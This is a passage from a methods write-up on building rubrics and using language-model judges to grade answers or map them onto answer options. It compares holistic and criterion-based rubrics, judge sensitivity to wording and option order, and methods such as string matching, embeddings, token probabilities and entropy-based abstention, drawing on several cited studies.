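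Some of these rules are matters of judgment. "Probably" may express real doubt, or it may just be how someone talks. If the evaluator thinks it is just a way of talking, graders should ignore it. Either way, the rubric needs a rule for such words, or one grader will give 0.5 where another gives 1.

Closest-option instructions are easy to adopt by accident. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source framework for grading with model judges. For items with several options, its default prompt reserves "not applicable" for cases such as missing attachments or garbled text, and tells the judge to "select the closest match instead" when an answer fits the options badly. That is reasonable for a quality scale, where some level always applies. But on the question about the colleague, the judge would have to score "I'd just correct it myself" as "say nothing".

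Benchmarks with an answer key need similar rules. In *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe practice at the UK's AI Security Institute, where experts write separate guidance for correct, partially correct and incorrect answers to each question. The model judge must treat the guidance as exhaustive and use no outside knowledge, but it should accept synonyms and longer descriptions with the same meaning. Refusals get their own grade, which also covers answers that avoid the question and offer a safer alternative. Grading refusals separately lets the evaluator calculate the share of correct answers among all questions and among those attempted.

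Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also revise questions and guidance together. If the guidance requires two items out of five, the question has to ask for two. If the question asks only for a prime minister's name, the guidance shouldn't add the election date, because a model judge may then mark a bare name as incomplete.

### One overall judgment or several criteria

With a holistic rubric, graders make one overall judgment, such as rating an essay's quality from 1 to 6. With an analytic rubric, they score criteria such as organization and word choice separately. Choosing the closest option resembles holistic grading because the grader considers everything at once, while giving each option its own match score resembles analytic grading.

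Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested how changes to a rubric affect agreement between model judges and people. One task was scoring school essays from assignments 1, 4 and 6 in the dataset. Assignment 1 asked for an opinion, and the other two asked about a text the students had read. The other task was judging how well five models had followed 50 instructions. Three experts rated each response from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about the parts of the instruction.

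The judges were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024. Each judge's score was an average weighted by the probabilities the model gave to the possible scores, so a judge that put 60% on 4 and 40% on 3 gave a score of 3.6. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau because model judges often use a narrower range of scores than people do, and this doesn't change tau. The human ratings always came from the original rubrics, and only the judges received edited ones.

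Each figure in the table below is the tau between a judge's scores and people's overall ratings. "Criteria" means the judge scored each criterion in a separate call. "Edited" means the judge also received three scored examples and, for the essays, more context about the task.

| Task | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, criteria | GPT-4o, edited | Llama, overall | Llama, criteria | Llama, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
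| Essay assignment 1 | 0.437 | 0.279 | 0.401 | 0.576 | 0.467 | 0.470 |
| Essay assignment 4 | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.682 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.707 |
| Essay assignment 6 | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.644 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| Instruction following | 0.536 | 0.474 | 0.459 | 0.470 | 0.421 | 0.424 |

Without the edits, splitting the judgment into criteria lowered tau in seven of the eight comparisons. Part of the drop probably comes from how the researchers combined the criteria. They ranked one essay above another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. An essay with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 therefore does not rank above one with 3 on everything, although most readers would prefer the first. For instruction following, they used the share of "yes" answers, which gives a trivial requirement the same weight as an essential one. They report no comparison with a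 weighted average, so it is unknown how much the essay rule lowered tau.

The criteria and the overall ratings also measure slightly different things. People who gave overall scores for assignment 1 had instructions to ignore spelling and grammar, while the criteria include writing conventions. Even between human overall ratings and human criterion ratings, tau was only 0.59 to 0.68 on the essays.

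The results are more mixed when the target is the human score on the same criterion. GPT-4o's tau was higher for most criteria than for the overall score on assignment 1, but lower for most criteria on the other two assignments. Huynh and colleagues suggest that splitting helped on assignment 1 because its overall rubric was especially complex. That explanation doesn't fit Llama, whose tau on assignment 1 was higher for the overall score than for any criterion.

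### Separate calls, examples and context

An evaluator can send a judge all the criteria in one call or send each one separately. On the essays, separate calls gave a higher tau for 8 of the 13 criteria with GPT-4o and for 12 of 13 with Llama. On instruction following, separate calls raised tau from 0.167 to 0.464 for GPT-4o and from 0.166 to 0.445 for Llama. With all the questions in one call, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes". The order of the criteria also affected the results. On assignment 4, GPT-4o did better in a shared call on the first criterion (0.696 against 0.673) but worse on the third (0.595 against 0.627).

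Adding examples and context raised GPT-4o's tau on all 13 essay criteria. For Llama, the same edits raised tau on five criteria, lowered it on seven and left it unchanged on one. The effects differed most on assignment 1, where both judges already scored each criterion in a separate call.

| Criterion, essay assignment 1 | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
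| Ideas | 0.474 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Organization | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.529 |
| Word choice | 0.452 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| Sentence fluency | 0.459 | 0.553 | 0.559 | 0.523 |
| Conventions | 0.362 | 0.472 | 0.491 | 0.487 |

All five gains for GPT-4o were statistically significant, and so were Llama's losses on organization, word choice and sentence fluency. The edits brought GPT-4o roughly to Llama's starting level. The examples may have corrected a mistake that GPT-4o made in reading these essays and Llama did not. An evaluator who tuned the rubric on GPT-4o and then switched to Llama to save money would have made Llama's scoring worse. The edits helped both judges on assignment 6, so adding examples does not always hurt Llama's scoring.

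More examples were not always better. The original overall rubrics for the essays included 10 to 18 examples. When Huynh and colleagues cut these to three, GPT-4o's tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 on assignment 1 but rose from 0.629 to 0.644 on assignment 6. Unlike the examples for assignment 6, those for assignment 1 came with explanations of their scores, so much of the benefit of examples may come from the explanations. On instruction following, three examples raised the tau for overall scores (from 0.470 to 0.578 for Llama), though not significantly. They did little for the yes-or-no questions, probably because the examples came from other instructions and answered different questions.

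No version of the rubric produces high agreement with human ratings where people disagree with each other. On instruction following, GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.792 with the human average when all three experts gave the same rating, 0.559 when two did, and 0.220 when all three gave different ratings. The last group made up about a fifth of the responses.

### The case for a single rubric

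*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways to prompt a grader. The single-rubric method gives the grader the experts' own rubric in one call. In metaprompting, a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, adding a persona for the grader and rules for edge cases. The list-of-items method asks about one required item per call and adds up the yes answers. Criteria decomposition has a model break the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. The fifth method uses DSPy, a program that automatically searches for a prompt with low error.

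The four benchmarks all had expert scores. PERSUADE consists of persuasive school essays (235 in this test), BioTAQ of 48 answers about laboratory biology, and TwistDNA of attempts by AI agents to order DNA. HarmBench has 596 responses to harmful requests, scored here from 0 for a refusal to 3 for full compliance. The five judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Error is the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.10 on HarmBench means 0.3 of a point. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the errors were:

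| Method | PERSUADE | BioTAQ | TwistDNA | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | not used | 0.144 | 0.086 | not used |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | not used | not used | 0.235 |
| DSPy | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

The single rubric was the cheapest method and was best or nearly best everywhere. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it did at least as well as small groups of nonexpert human graders on the essays and the biology answers, at about 1/1,500 of the cost. Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default.

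Their headline result, a fall in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from using better judges. It compares the single rubric on these judges with the single rubric on weaker ones, GPT-4.1 nano for TwistDNA and an older model, Prometheus, for HarmBench. The table above compares the methods, and it shows almost no difference between three of them on essays.

The worst results may be due more to a few bad prompts than to bad methods. On HarmBench, four of the five judges had almost the same error under metaprompting, 0.436 or 0.437, although their errors with the single rubric ranged from 0.098 to 0.146. On TwistDNA, four judges had the same error, 0.188, with DSPy. Different models would rarely have the same error independently, so the rewritten prompts probably pushed them all towards the same scores. Automatic rewriting is still risky, because an evaluator who had not checked against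 expert scores would have missed these errors.

### The case for splitting the rubric

Rao and Callison-Burch's framework instead scores each criterion in a separate call by default, and they give three reasons. Separate scores reduce halo effects, in which a good impression on one point raises the scores on others. Separate scores also let the evaluator calculate kappa for each criterion to find the unreliable ones, and they show what went wrong, which a total cannot do. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, also makes the last point. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges criteria separately because of halo effects, which psychologists have documented in human raters since 1920.

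Rao and Callison-Burch's tests show how a detailed breakdown can reveal a judge's weaknesses. On 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash judged response length correctly 81% of the time, but it caught 70% of the responses that were too short and only 14% of those that were too long. On college chemistry answers with 27 yes-or-no criteria, the same judge agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of decisions, and on 80.7% when given five graded examples. However, Rao and Callison-Burch did not test a holistic rubric on the same data, so their results don't show that splitting a rubric into separate criteria makes the total score more accurate.

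Much of the apparent conflict with RAND comes from a difference in purpose. Dev and colleagues measured how close the total score came to an expert's, while Rao and Callison-Burch mostly want to know which parts of a response failed. An evaluator can reasonably use a single rubric for the first purpose and separate criteria for the second.

It also matters where the criteria come from. For the chemistry answers, people wrote the criteria, and the human graders marked each one. In RAND's decomposition, a model derived the criteria from a holistic rubric, and an algorithm set their weights using 85 synthetic examples. Experts had given each real response only an overall score, so the weighted criteria had to reproduce a judgment that nobody had made criterion by criterion. Dev and colleagues suspect that their method overfitted the synthetic data.

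Adding up scores for separate criteria also cannot let one failed criterion rule out a response. Under the HarmBench rubric, a response to a request for harmful code does not count unless it contains code, however helpful its explanation is. A weighted sum would still give the explanation some credit. This may be why decomposition more than doubled GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench but made almost no difference on essays, where a strength can make up for a weakness.

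Which method works better may also depend on the size of the judge. On BioTAQ, where a rubric could have up to 22 items, the list-of-items method had a lower error than the single rubric for the three smaller judges (0.155 against 0.263 for Claude 3.5 Haiku) and a higher error for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Most of these differences were within the margin of error. The amount of guidance could also matter. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that detailed guidelines improved agreement with people on overall scores, while short keywords usually worked better for separate criteria. A comparison that words both kinds of rubric in the same style would therefore favor one of them.

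### How much the wording matters

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two common ways of making a rubric clearer. Its benchmark has 101 research tasks for AI systems that search the web and write long reports, with 2,593 human-written criteria, about 26 per task. The researchers measured how well model judges agreed with nine human annotators by calculating F1 for each possible verdict and averaging the results.

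F1 rose by 1 to 4 points out of 100 when each criterion kept the expert's wording and gained a few short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy. It fell by 15 to 22 points when a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria. Sharma and colleagues think the expansions shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

They also compared two-level verdicts (satisfied or not) with three-level ones that allowed "partially satisfied", worth half the weight. F1 was 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Some of that drop occurs because three verdicts are harder to match by chance than two. The rest suggests that graders disagree about what "partially" means. The three systems ranked in the same order either way. The lower F1 is a reason to offer only a few weights in a mapping rubric and to define each one, as the commitment rubric does with 0.5.

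Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked whether the wording of a criterion can drive the verdict regardless of the answer. They trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. The classifiers did better than chance on medical conversations and on the *ResearchRubrics* tasks. This is weak evidence of a fault, since some requirements are harder to meet, and one can guess from the wording that most responses will fail them.

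In their second, more telling test, a model wrote two responses for each of 493 medical conversations, one meant to satisfy a criterion and the other meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in the expected direction in only 37.7% of pairs. The researchers then kept the response and reversed the criterion, which should have reversed the verdict. It did so in 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for those from another. Some of the reversed texts may have been faulty, because a small model wrote them. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small, and Bagaria and colleagues tried no larger one, so the percentages are weak evidence about current frontier models. The test is easy to repeat on any judge.

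Another approach is to settle the interpretation of the criteria once. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns a human rubric into a fixed scoring protocol in which the judge must tie each score to evidence in the text. The protocol's scores changed less than those of other methods when the researchers reworded the rubric or reordered the criteria without changing the meaning. Its scores also agreed better with human scores in most settings.

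### From essays to option lists

Most of this evidence concerns essays and quality ratings, and none of these studies tested rubrics for mapping opinions onto a list of options. A quality rating places a text on a scale from bad to good, while a mapping rubric is used to identify which position the text expresses. Findings about how model judges handle instructions will probably carry over, but most findings about how to combine criteria probably won't.

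Judges should differ on mapping too, because they differed on every task tested. In the chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch, changing the judge lowered accuracy from 60% to 19%, a far larger effect than any change to the prompt had. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring students' answers, advises checking against human ratings for each task and criterion, because the best setup varies. An evaluator who switches judges should therefore test the mapping rubric again, even if its text hasn't changed.

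Examples should help most when they come from the same question, because an answer to a different question would show the judge little about where A ends and B begins. For the question about the colleague, the examples should be real pilot answers, especially ones near a boundary, each with an agreed label and a sentence explaining it. A language model can suggest extra wording, but a person should compare every suggestion with the original before graders see it.

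The preference for a single rubric in essay grading is less likely to transfer to scoring options. Essay criteria add up to a total, and adding them caused much of the trouble. Options are alternatives, so the evaluator can keep scores of 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B without adding them. Scoring each option in a separate call would avoid the bias towards "yes" that appeared when judges answered many questions at once. But the judge would no longer see the other options, and "speak to the colleague first" is easier to interpret next to "tell the manager at once". A sensible compromise is to include the whole list in every call and ask for the match score of one option. If that costs too much, the evaluator can score all the options in one call and shuffle their order between answers.

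The reversal test needs only small changes. The evaluator writes pairs of answers that differ only in the deciding detail, such as "I'd tell her before anyone else" and "I'd tell our manager before anyone else", and checks that the weight moves from B to A. Then the evaluator swaps the descriptions of A and B in the rubric, keeps the answers the same and checks that the weights on A and B swap too. If they don't, the judge is responding to the letters or to its own interpretation of the question, and refining the descriptions further is unlikely to help.

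## Turning an answer into a label

Once the rubric is ready, people can use it to label a few hundred answers by hand. For thousands, evaluators use one or more of eight automatic methods.

| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | The answer and each option's letter or words | One option or none | Misses paraphrases |
| Embedding similarity | The answer and each option, as lists of numbers | A similarity for each option | Rewards a shared topic even when the position differs |
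| Trained classifier | One answer-option pair at a time | A probability that the pair matches | Poor results on answers unlike the training examples |
| Judge picks one option | Question, answer and all options | One option or N | Label changes with the order of the options |
| Judge scores each option | Question, answer and the option to score | A match score for each option | Round numbers and ties |
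| Judge states a distribution | Question, answer and all options | Weights that sum to 1 | Hides a poor fit if N is missing |
| Token probabilities | The judge's probabilities for its next word | A weight for each option | The judge starts its reply with some other word |
| Repeated sampling | Several replies from one judge | The share of replies for each option | Repeats the judge's bias |

### String matching

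A string-matching program searches the answer for an option's letter or words. It works best when respondents have seen the options and end their answers with a set phrase such as "The answer is B". The program can then find the letter with a regular expression, a pattern for locating text.

Even then, pattern matching misses some answers. On MMLU-Pro, *ABCD* (2026) found the expected phrase in over 95% of outputs for most models, but in only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because they left out spaces. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) lost 17% of responses on average because its patterns could not find the answer or the model's stated confidence. Such losses can change a ranking. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), scoring by regular expression moved Qwen-3 32B down 18 places on multiple-choice tasks and the much smaller Gemma-3 4B up 6.

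Evaluators differ on what to do with answers that no pattern matches. *ABCD* picks an option at random if the model gives no answer, which adds noise and sometimes awards a point by chance. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends only the unmatched answers to a model judge. It leaves any the judge can't resolve out of the accuracy figure, and records in every row which method produced the label. That record is worth copying, since it lets a reader recalculate the score without the answers the judge labelled. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a model's reading where there is one and the patterns otherwise. This costs more, but it catches cases where a pattern matches the wrong text. For example, a pattern that takes the first letter after "answer" will read "the answer is B" as option I.

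When the options are phrases, the program can instead score each option by the fraction of its words that appear in the answer. The answer "I'd talk to her first and tell our manager if she didn't fix it" shares "tell" and "manager" with option A (tell the manager at once), which is two of the option's five words. It shares "to" and "first" with option B (speak to the colleague first), also two of five. The options tie, though most people would choose B.

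### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program does this for the answer and for each option, then calculates the cosine similarity between the answer's list and each option's list. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The program uses the option most similar to the answer as the label.

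Options such as "3" or "somewhat likely" contain too little text to compare with an answer by embedding, so evaluators write anchor statements to use instead. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) uses six sets of anchors, each with one short statement for every point on a five-point scale of purchase intent, and compares every free-text answer with them. The anchors in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) sound like real customers. For example, the anchor for the lowest point on the satisfaction scale begins "Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time". Anchors that resemble real answers should work better than the formal wording of a scale, because embeddings reflect style as well as meaning.

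Embedding similarity separates good matches from bad ones better for short texts than for long ones. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical question answering, compared similarity scores with the verdicts of a model judge. Answers that the judge accepted had an average similarity of 0.695 to the correct answer, and those it rejected averaged 0.284. When the task was to reconstruct a whole question, which is longer, the averages were 0.571 for accepted texts and 0.431 for rejected ones. A cut-off that works for the short answers would be much less reliable for the reconstructed questions.

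A low similarity can also mean either that an answer contradicts an option or that the two are about different things. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares people's and models' answers about driving scenes, found low similarity between answers in both cases. It replaced the embeddings with a judge that first decides whether two answers are comparable and only then whether they agree. For example, "I'd just correct it myself" and "I wouldn't speak to her first" might both have a low similarity to option B, but only the second answer rejects it.

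### A classifier for each answer-option pair

A trained classifier takes the answer and one option and estimates the probability that they match. The program repeats this for every option and picks the one with the highest probability. Because the classifier scores one pair at a time, it can handle a question with any number of options.

*An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) compared four such classifiers with a word-counting program like the one above. All four were versions of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and were trained on about 35,000 examples. Most of the examples were built from templates such as "The evidence strongly supports" followed by an option. Three classifiers abstained when their probabilities were spread widely over the options, and these three differed in how many unmatchable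 answers their training included. The fourth treated "none" as one more option.

The test answers came from language models responding to three sets of questions. The Regulatory Focus Questionnaire (RFQ) is a psychological test with five-point scales, ARC has school science questions with four options, and the MMLU-Pro questions had between two and ten options. Annotators marked 10% of the RFQ answers, 3% of the ARC answers and 22% of the MMLU-Pro answers as matching no option. The table gives the share of answers that each method labelled correctly.

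| Method | RFQ (1,068 answers) | ARC (481) | MMLU-Pro (498) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-counting program | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Classifier with "none" as an option | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Spread-based, no unmatchable answers in training | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Spread-based, some unmatchable answers | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Spread-based, more training on "none" | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The program performed best on all three sets and needed no training. However, the respondents had seen the options, and for two of the sets they were also told to answer using only those options. Most answers therefore repeated an option's wording, which is ideal for a program that counts words.

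The annotation rules also helped it. Annotators had to label a paraphrase "none" unless it included the option's number or letter. Asked whether they were typically unable to get what they wanted out of life, one respondent wrote that they were "rarely, if ever, unable to achieve my goals". Most readers would map that to "never or seldom", but the correct label under the rules was "none", so a program that missed the meaning was scored as correct. Stroligo and colleagues acknowledge that more lenient annotation might favour the classifiers. They also discarded answers on which two annotators disagreed, including 126 of 600 for MMLU-Pro, although a soft label would be most useful for those answers.

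The result supports using string matching to clean up answers written with the options visible. For answers written without the options, the evidence favors trained models. Stroligo and colleagues cite earlier work on open-ended survey questions in which trained classifiers beat a method that needed no training, and *BERT-as-a-Judge* recommends a trained model of the same family over word matching.

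### Judges that pick one option

A model judge reads the question, the options and the answer, and returns one letter. It can interpret "have a word with her" as speaking to the colleague. The evaluator has to specify in the prompt whether the judge may abstain. In *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026), the judge picks the option closest in meaning and returns Z if none is similar. The questionnaire software qstn adds a label for "no answer" only if the evaluator supplies one, so the default settings may force a choice without the evaluator noticing.

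Judges and people often disagree about when to abstain. The judge that Grief-Albert and colleagues used for opinion questions could abstain by returning X for an unusable response. On a sample of 200 responses, it agreed with a member of the research team 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. On the 146 responses for which both chose an option, agreement was 81% and kappa was 0.72. These figures imply about 52 disagreements, including about 24 in which one grader chose an option and the other abstained.

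In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) tested how much the matching step matters. Four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini) answered 1,140 questions from MMLU, either with the options hidden or with the options visible and an instruction to write out the text of the right one. Each answer went to one of two matchers. The first was the same model, instructed to choose the closest option. The second was a program that looked for an exact match, then for one text contained in the other, then for the highest embedding similarity. If no similarity reached 0.30, the program left the question unscored, which counted as wrong.

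They also rotated the order of the options and recorded the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen option changed between rotations. The table shows accuracy, followed by the flip rate in brackets, both in per cent.

| Options and matcher | GPT | Claude | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, model | 81.6 (12.6) | 83.1 (16.5) | 68.5 (31.8) | 59.4 (49.4) |
| Hidden, program | 46.7 (0) | 44.7 (0) | 40.7 (0) | 37.4 (0) |
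| Visible, model | 84.2 (16.8) | 83.0 (20.6) | 73.3 (31.8) | 63.1 (53.8) |
| Visible, program | 83.4 (16.9) | 86.2 (16.0) | 59.2 (29.4) | 59.0 (51.6) |

When the options were hidden, both matchers received the same answers, so the gap of 22 to 38 points comes entirely from the matching. The program did well when the options were visible because most respondents had copied an option's text. A second set of questions, from ARC, showed the same pattern.

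The gap probably overstates how well the models match answers to options. Each model received the question again while matching, so it could have answered the question again instead of picking the option closest to its earlier answer. Measuring accuracy against the key can't detect this. An evaluator can test a judge for it by submitting wrong answers and counting how often the judge matches them to the correct option.

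The flip rates in the first row are more worrying for anyone using a judge. Only the order of the options changed between rotations, yet Llama gave different labels on half of the questions, and even GPT-4.1 mini did on one in eight. A few of these changes may be random variation in the hosted models. All four models are small, so larger judges may be steadier, but the test is easy to repeat with them. A low flip rate alone doesn't show that a method is accurate, since the program never flipped and was wrong more than half the time.

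### Judges that score each option

An evaluator can get a soft label directly by asking a judge to score how well the answer matches each option. The judge receives the answer with one option at a time and returns a number from 0 to 100. If the evaluator also needs a hard label, the option with the highest score becomes that label.

Hanna and Feng tried a similar format on respondents. They showed each model a question with one possible answer at a time and asked for its confidence that the answer was correct. The models mostly gave round numbers. At least 99% of the scores from GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen and Llama were multiples of 5, and about nine in ten of Llama's were multiples of 10. As a result, two or more options often tied for the top score. On MMLU, this happened on 6% of questions for Claude, 15% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Qwen and 27% for Llama. Qwen's accuracy could be anywhere from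 60% to 78%, depending on how one breaks the ties.

A tie does less harm in a soft label than in a hard one. If an answer fits A and B equally well, the evaluator can record 80 for both. For a hard label, a second call that shows the judge only the tied options is better than an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

Scoring options in isolation also lowers accuracy when one option refers to another. On the 78 MMLU questions with options like "all of the above", accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower when the models saw each option alone than when they saw the whole list. This is another reason to include every option in the prompt, even when the judge scores only one.

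### Distributions, token probabilities and repeated sampling

The other three methods produce weights that sum to 1. The simplest is to ask the judge for the weights, for instance "A 0.3, B 0.7, C 0, N 0". This method covers all the options in one call and works with any model. The prompt has to include N and explain what the weights mean. Calibration has to be checked to know whether the stated weights can be trusted.

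A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the judge has to reply with a single letter, the evaluator can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and N instead of taking only the most likely letter. The evaluator needs a model that exposes these token probabilities, and some providers return only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely option may be missing.

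The method fails when the judge starts with something else, such as "My answer is B", because the first token then carries no information about the choice. It also works poorly when options start with the same word. In qstn, the token "Strongly" would count towards both "Strongly agree" and "Strongly disagree", and according to a comment in the code, overlapping options still need a proper fix. Labelling the options with single letters avoids this. If the judge reasons before it answers, the probability of B will be nearly 1 once it has written "so the closest option is B", however hesitant the reasoning was.

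Repeated sampling avoids that problem. The evaluator sends the same answer to the judge ten times, with the randomness setting (temperature) above zero, and counts the labels. If seven replies are B, B gets a weight of 0.7. This works without access to token probabilities and includes the variation between different lines of reasoning, but it costs ten times as much. Unlike votes from several graders, the ten labels all come from one judge, so if it misreads "copy in our manager" every time, all ten will agree on the wrong option.

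Given the flip rates above, it makes sense to change the order of the options between samples. Hanna and Feng did this for models answering questions directly, and took a majority vote over all the rotations. On MMLU, the vote raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 2.8 points. For a soft label, the spread of the votes matters more than the winning option because it shows which labels depend on the order.

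### What normalising destroys

Dividing match scores by their total (normalising them) hides whether the fit was strong or weak. An answer that scores 80 for A, 40 for B and 0 for C gets the weights 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The answer "I'd ask a friend outside the company what to do" fits none of the options and scores 8, 4 and 0, but it gets the same weights.

Normalising also distorts the overall results. If 100 out of 1,000 respondents give answers that fit none of options A, B and C, normalising still spreads 100 full votes over the three, so these respondents account for a tenth of the reported opinion.

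Another common formula, softmax, raises the constant e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of the results. The label depends only on the differences between scores, so an answer that scores 0.9 on all three options gets the same label as one that scores 0.1 on all three, with one third on each option.

Normalised token probabilities have the same flaw. The qstn parser adds up the probabilities for each option and divides by their sum, however small it is. If a judge assigns 0.02 to A, 0.01 to B and 0.97 to starting its reply with "I", the parser returns 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. An evaluator should record the sum before dividing, because a sum of 0.03 means that the judge was not really choosing between the options.

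If the weights have to sum to 1, one remedy is to give N a score of 100 minus the highest match score before normalising. The first answer's scores are then 80, 40, 0 and 20, which normalise to 0.57, 0.29, 0 and 0.14. The second answer's scores are 8, 4, 0 and 92, which normalise to 0.08, 0.04, 0 and 0.88. The formula is arbitrary, but it gives the two answers different labels.

### Why entropy is a poor test for abstention

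Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. For weights p₁ to p_k it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_k log p_k),

and dividing by log k puts it on a scale from 0, when one option has all the weight, to 1, when every option has the same weight. Some classifiers abstain when the entropy exceeds a threshold, on the theory that an answer that fits no option will leave the classifier undecided.

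An answer that fits two options well also produces an even spread. Here are three answers to the question about the colleague's error, with plausible match scores between 0 and 1:

| Answer | Scores for A, B, C | Normalised | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd email her and copy in our manager" | 0.90, 0.90, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.63 |
| "I'd ask a friend outside the company" | 0.10, 0.10, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.63 |
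| "I'd just correct it myself" | 0, 0.01, 0.10 | 0, 0.09, 0.91 | 0.28 |

No threshold can separate the first answer from the second. A threshold of 0.5 would discard the first, which clearly expresses both A and B, and keep the third as a confident C, although it fits none of the options.

This went wrong in an experiment by Stroligo and colleagues. For each classifier and each set of questions, they tried thresholds from 0 to 1 and kept the one that gave the best result on the test answers themselves, which should have made the method look better than it was. On ARC and MMLU-Pro the best thresholds were between 0.98 and 1.0. Entropy on this scale can't exceed 1, so the three classifiers could hardly ever abstain, and they identified none of the unmatchable answers. Lower thresholds evidently did no better, probably because they also rejected correctly matched answers. This counts against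 Stroligo and colleagues' suggestion that the thresholds may have been too high. Because 22% of the MMLU-Pro answers matched none of the options, a classifier that never abstained could score at most 0.78 there.

Researchers have studied the same question for longer in image classifiers. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) discusses the argument that entropy alone cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) tested detectors for both. Measures based on a classifier's output probabilities were good at finding ambiguous images, such as one halfway between two digits. Several detectors built to find unfamiliar images found them but missed the ambiguous ones. One of these detectors was almost perfect at detecting pictures of clothes among handwritten digits.

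Evaluators should likewise apply two tests to the scores before normalising them. First, if the highest score is low, say below 0.5, the label is N. Second, if two or more options reach 0.5, the answer spans them and a soft label is appropriate. In the table, these tests give the email answer a soft label and the other two answers N. The cut-off of 0.5 is only a starting point, and evaluators should set it using answers that people have labelled.

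### Eight methods on simulated survey answers

*Survey Response Generation* is the largest comparison of ways to get a fixed answer out of a language model, with 32 million simulated answers. Ten open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, predicted real survey participants' answers from descriptions of those participants. The surveys covered voting in the 2016 US presidential election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, as well as seven questions on social change in the US.

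Three of the eight methods read token probabilities from the first token of the reply, the first token with only valid options allowed, or the token after a fixed opening such as "My answer is". Another three restricted the output to one option, to reasoning followed by one option, or to a stated distribution over the options. The last two let the model write freely and then had the same model classify the text into one option or a distribution.

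The researchers judged the methods on accuracy, robustness, and distributional fit. Accuracy is how often simulated answers matched the real person's answers, measured by an F1 score that gives rare options the same importance as common ones. Robustness is how well a model's answers agreed with and without letters on the options and with the option order reversed, measured by a version of kappa for several raters. Distributional fit is how close the simulated share of people choosing each option was to the real share in groups such as women or Texans. A distance of 0.10 means that a tenth of the group would have to change their answers for the shares to match.

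In the table, accuracy and distance are differences from the first-token method, after adjusting for the model and the option format. Higher is better for accuracy and robustness, and lower is better for distance. The robustness figures are for the models with 32 to 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy, US 2016 | Accuracy, Germany 2025 | Robustness | Distance, US 2016 | Distance, Germany 2025 |
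|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| First token, options only | +0.082 | +0.066 | 0.53 | +0.105 | −0.069 |
| Token after fixed opening | +0.013 | +0.059 | 0.32 | +0.049 | −0.202 |
| One option | +0.148 | +0.218 | 0.74 | +0.045 | −0.287 |
| Reasoning, then one option | +0.138 | +0.196 | 0.69 | +0.061 | −0.312 |
| Stated distribution | +0.118 | +0.216 | 0.60 | −0.028 | −0.296 |
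| Free text, then one option | +0.127 | +0.184 | 0.76 | +0.072 | −0.306 |
| Free text, then distribution | +0.114 | +0.177 | 0.69 | +0.038 | −0.319 |

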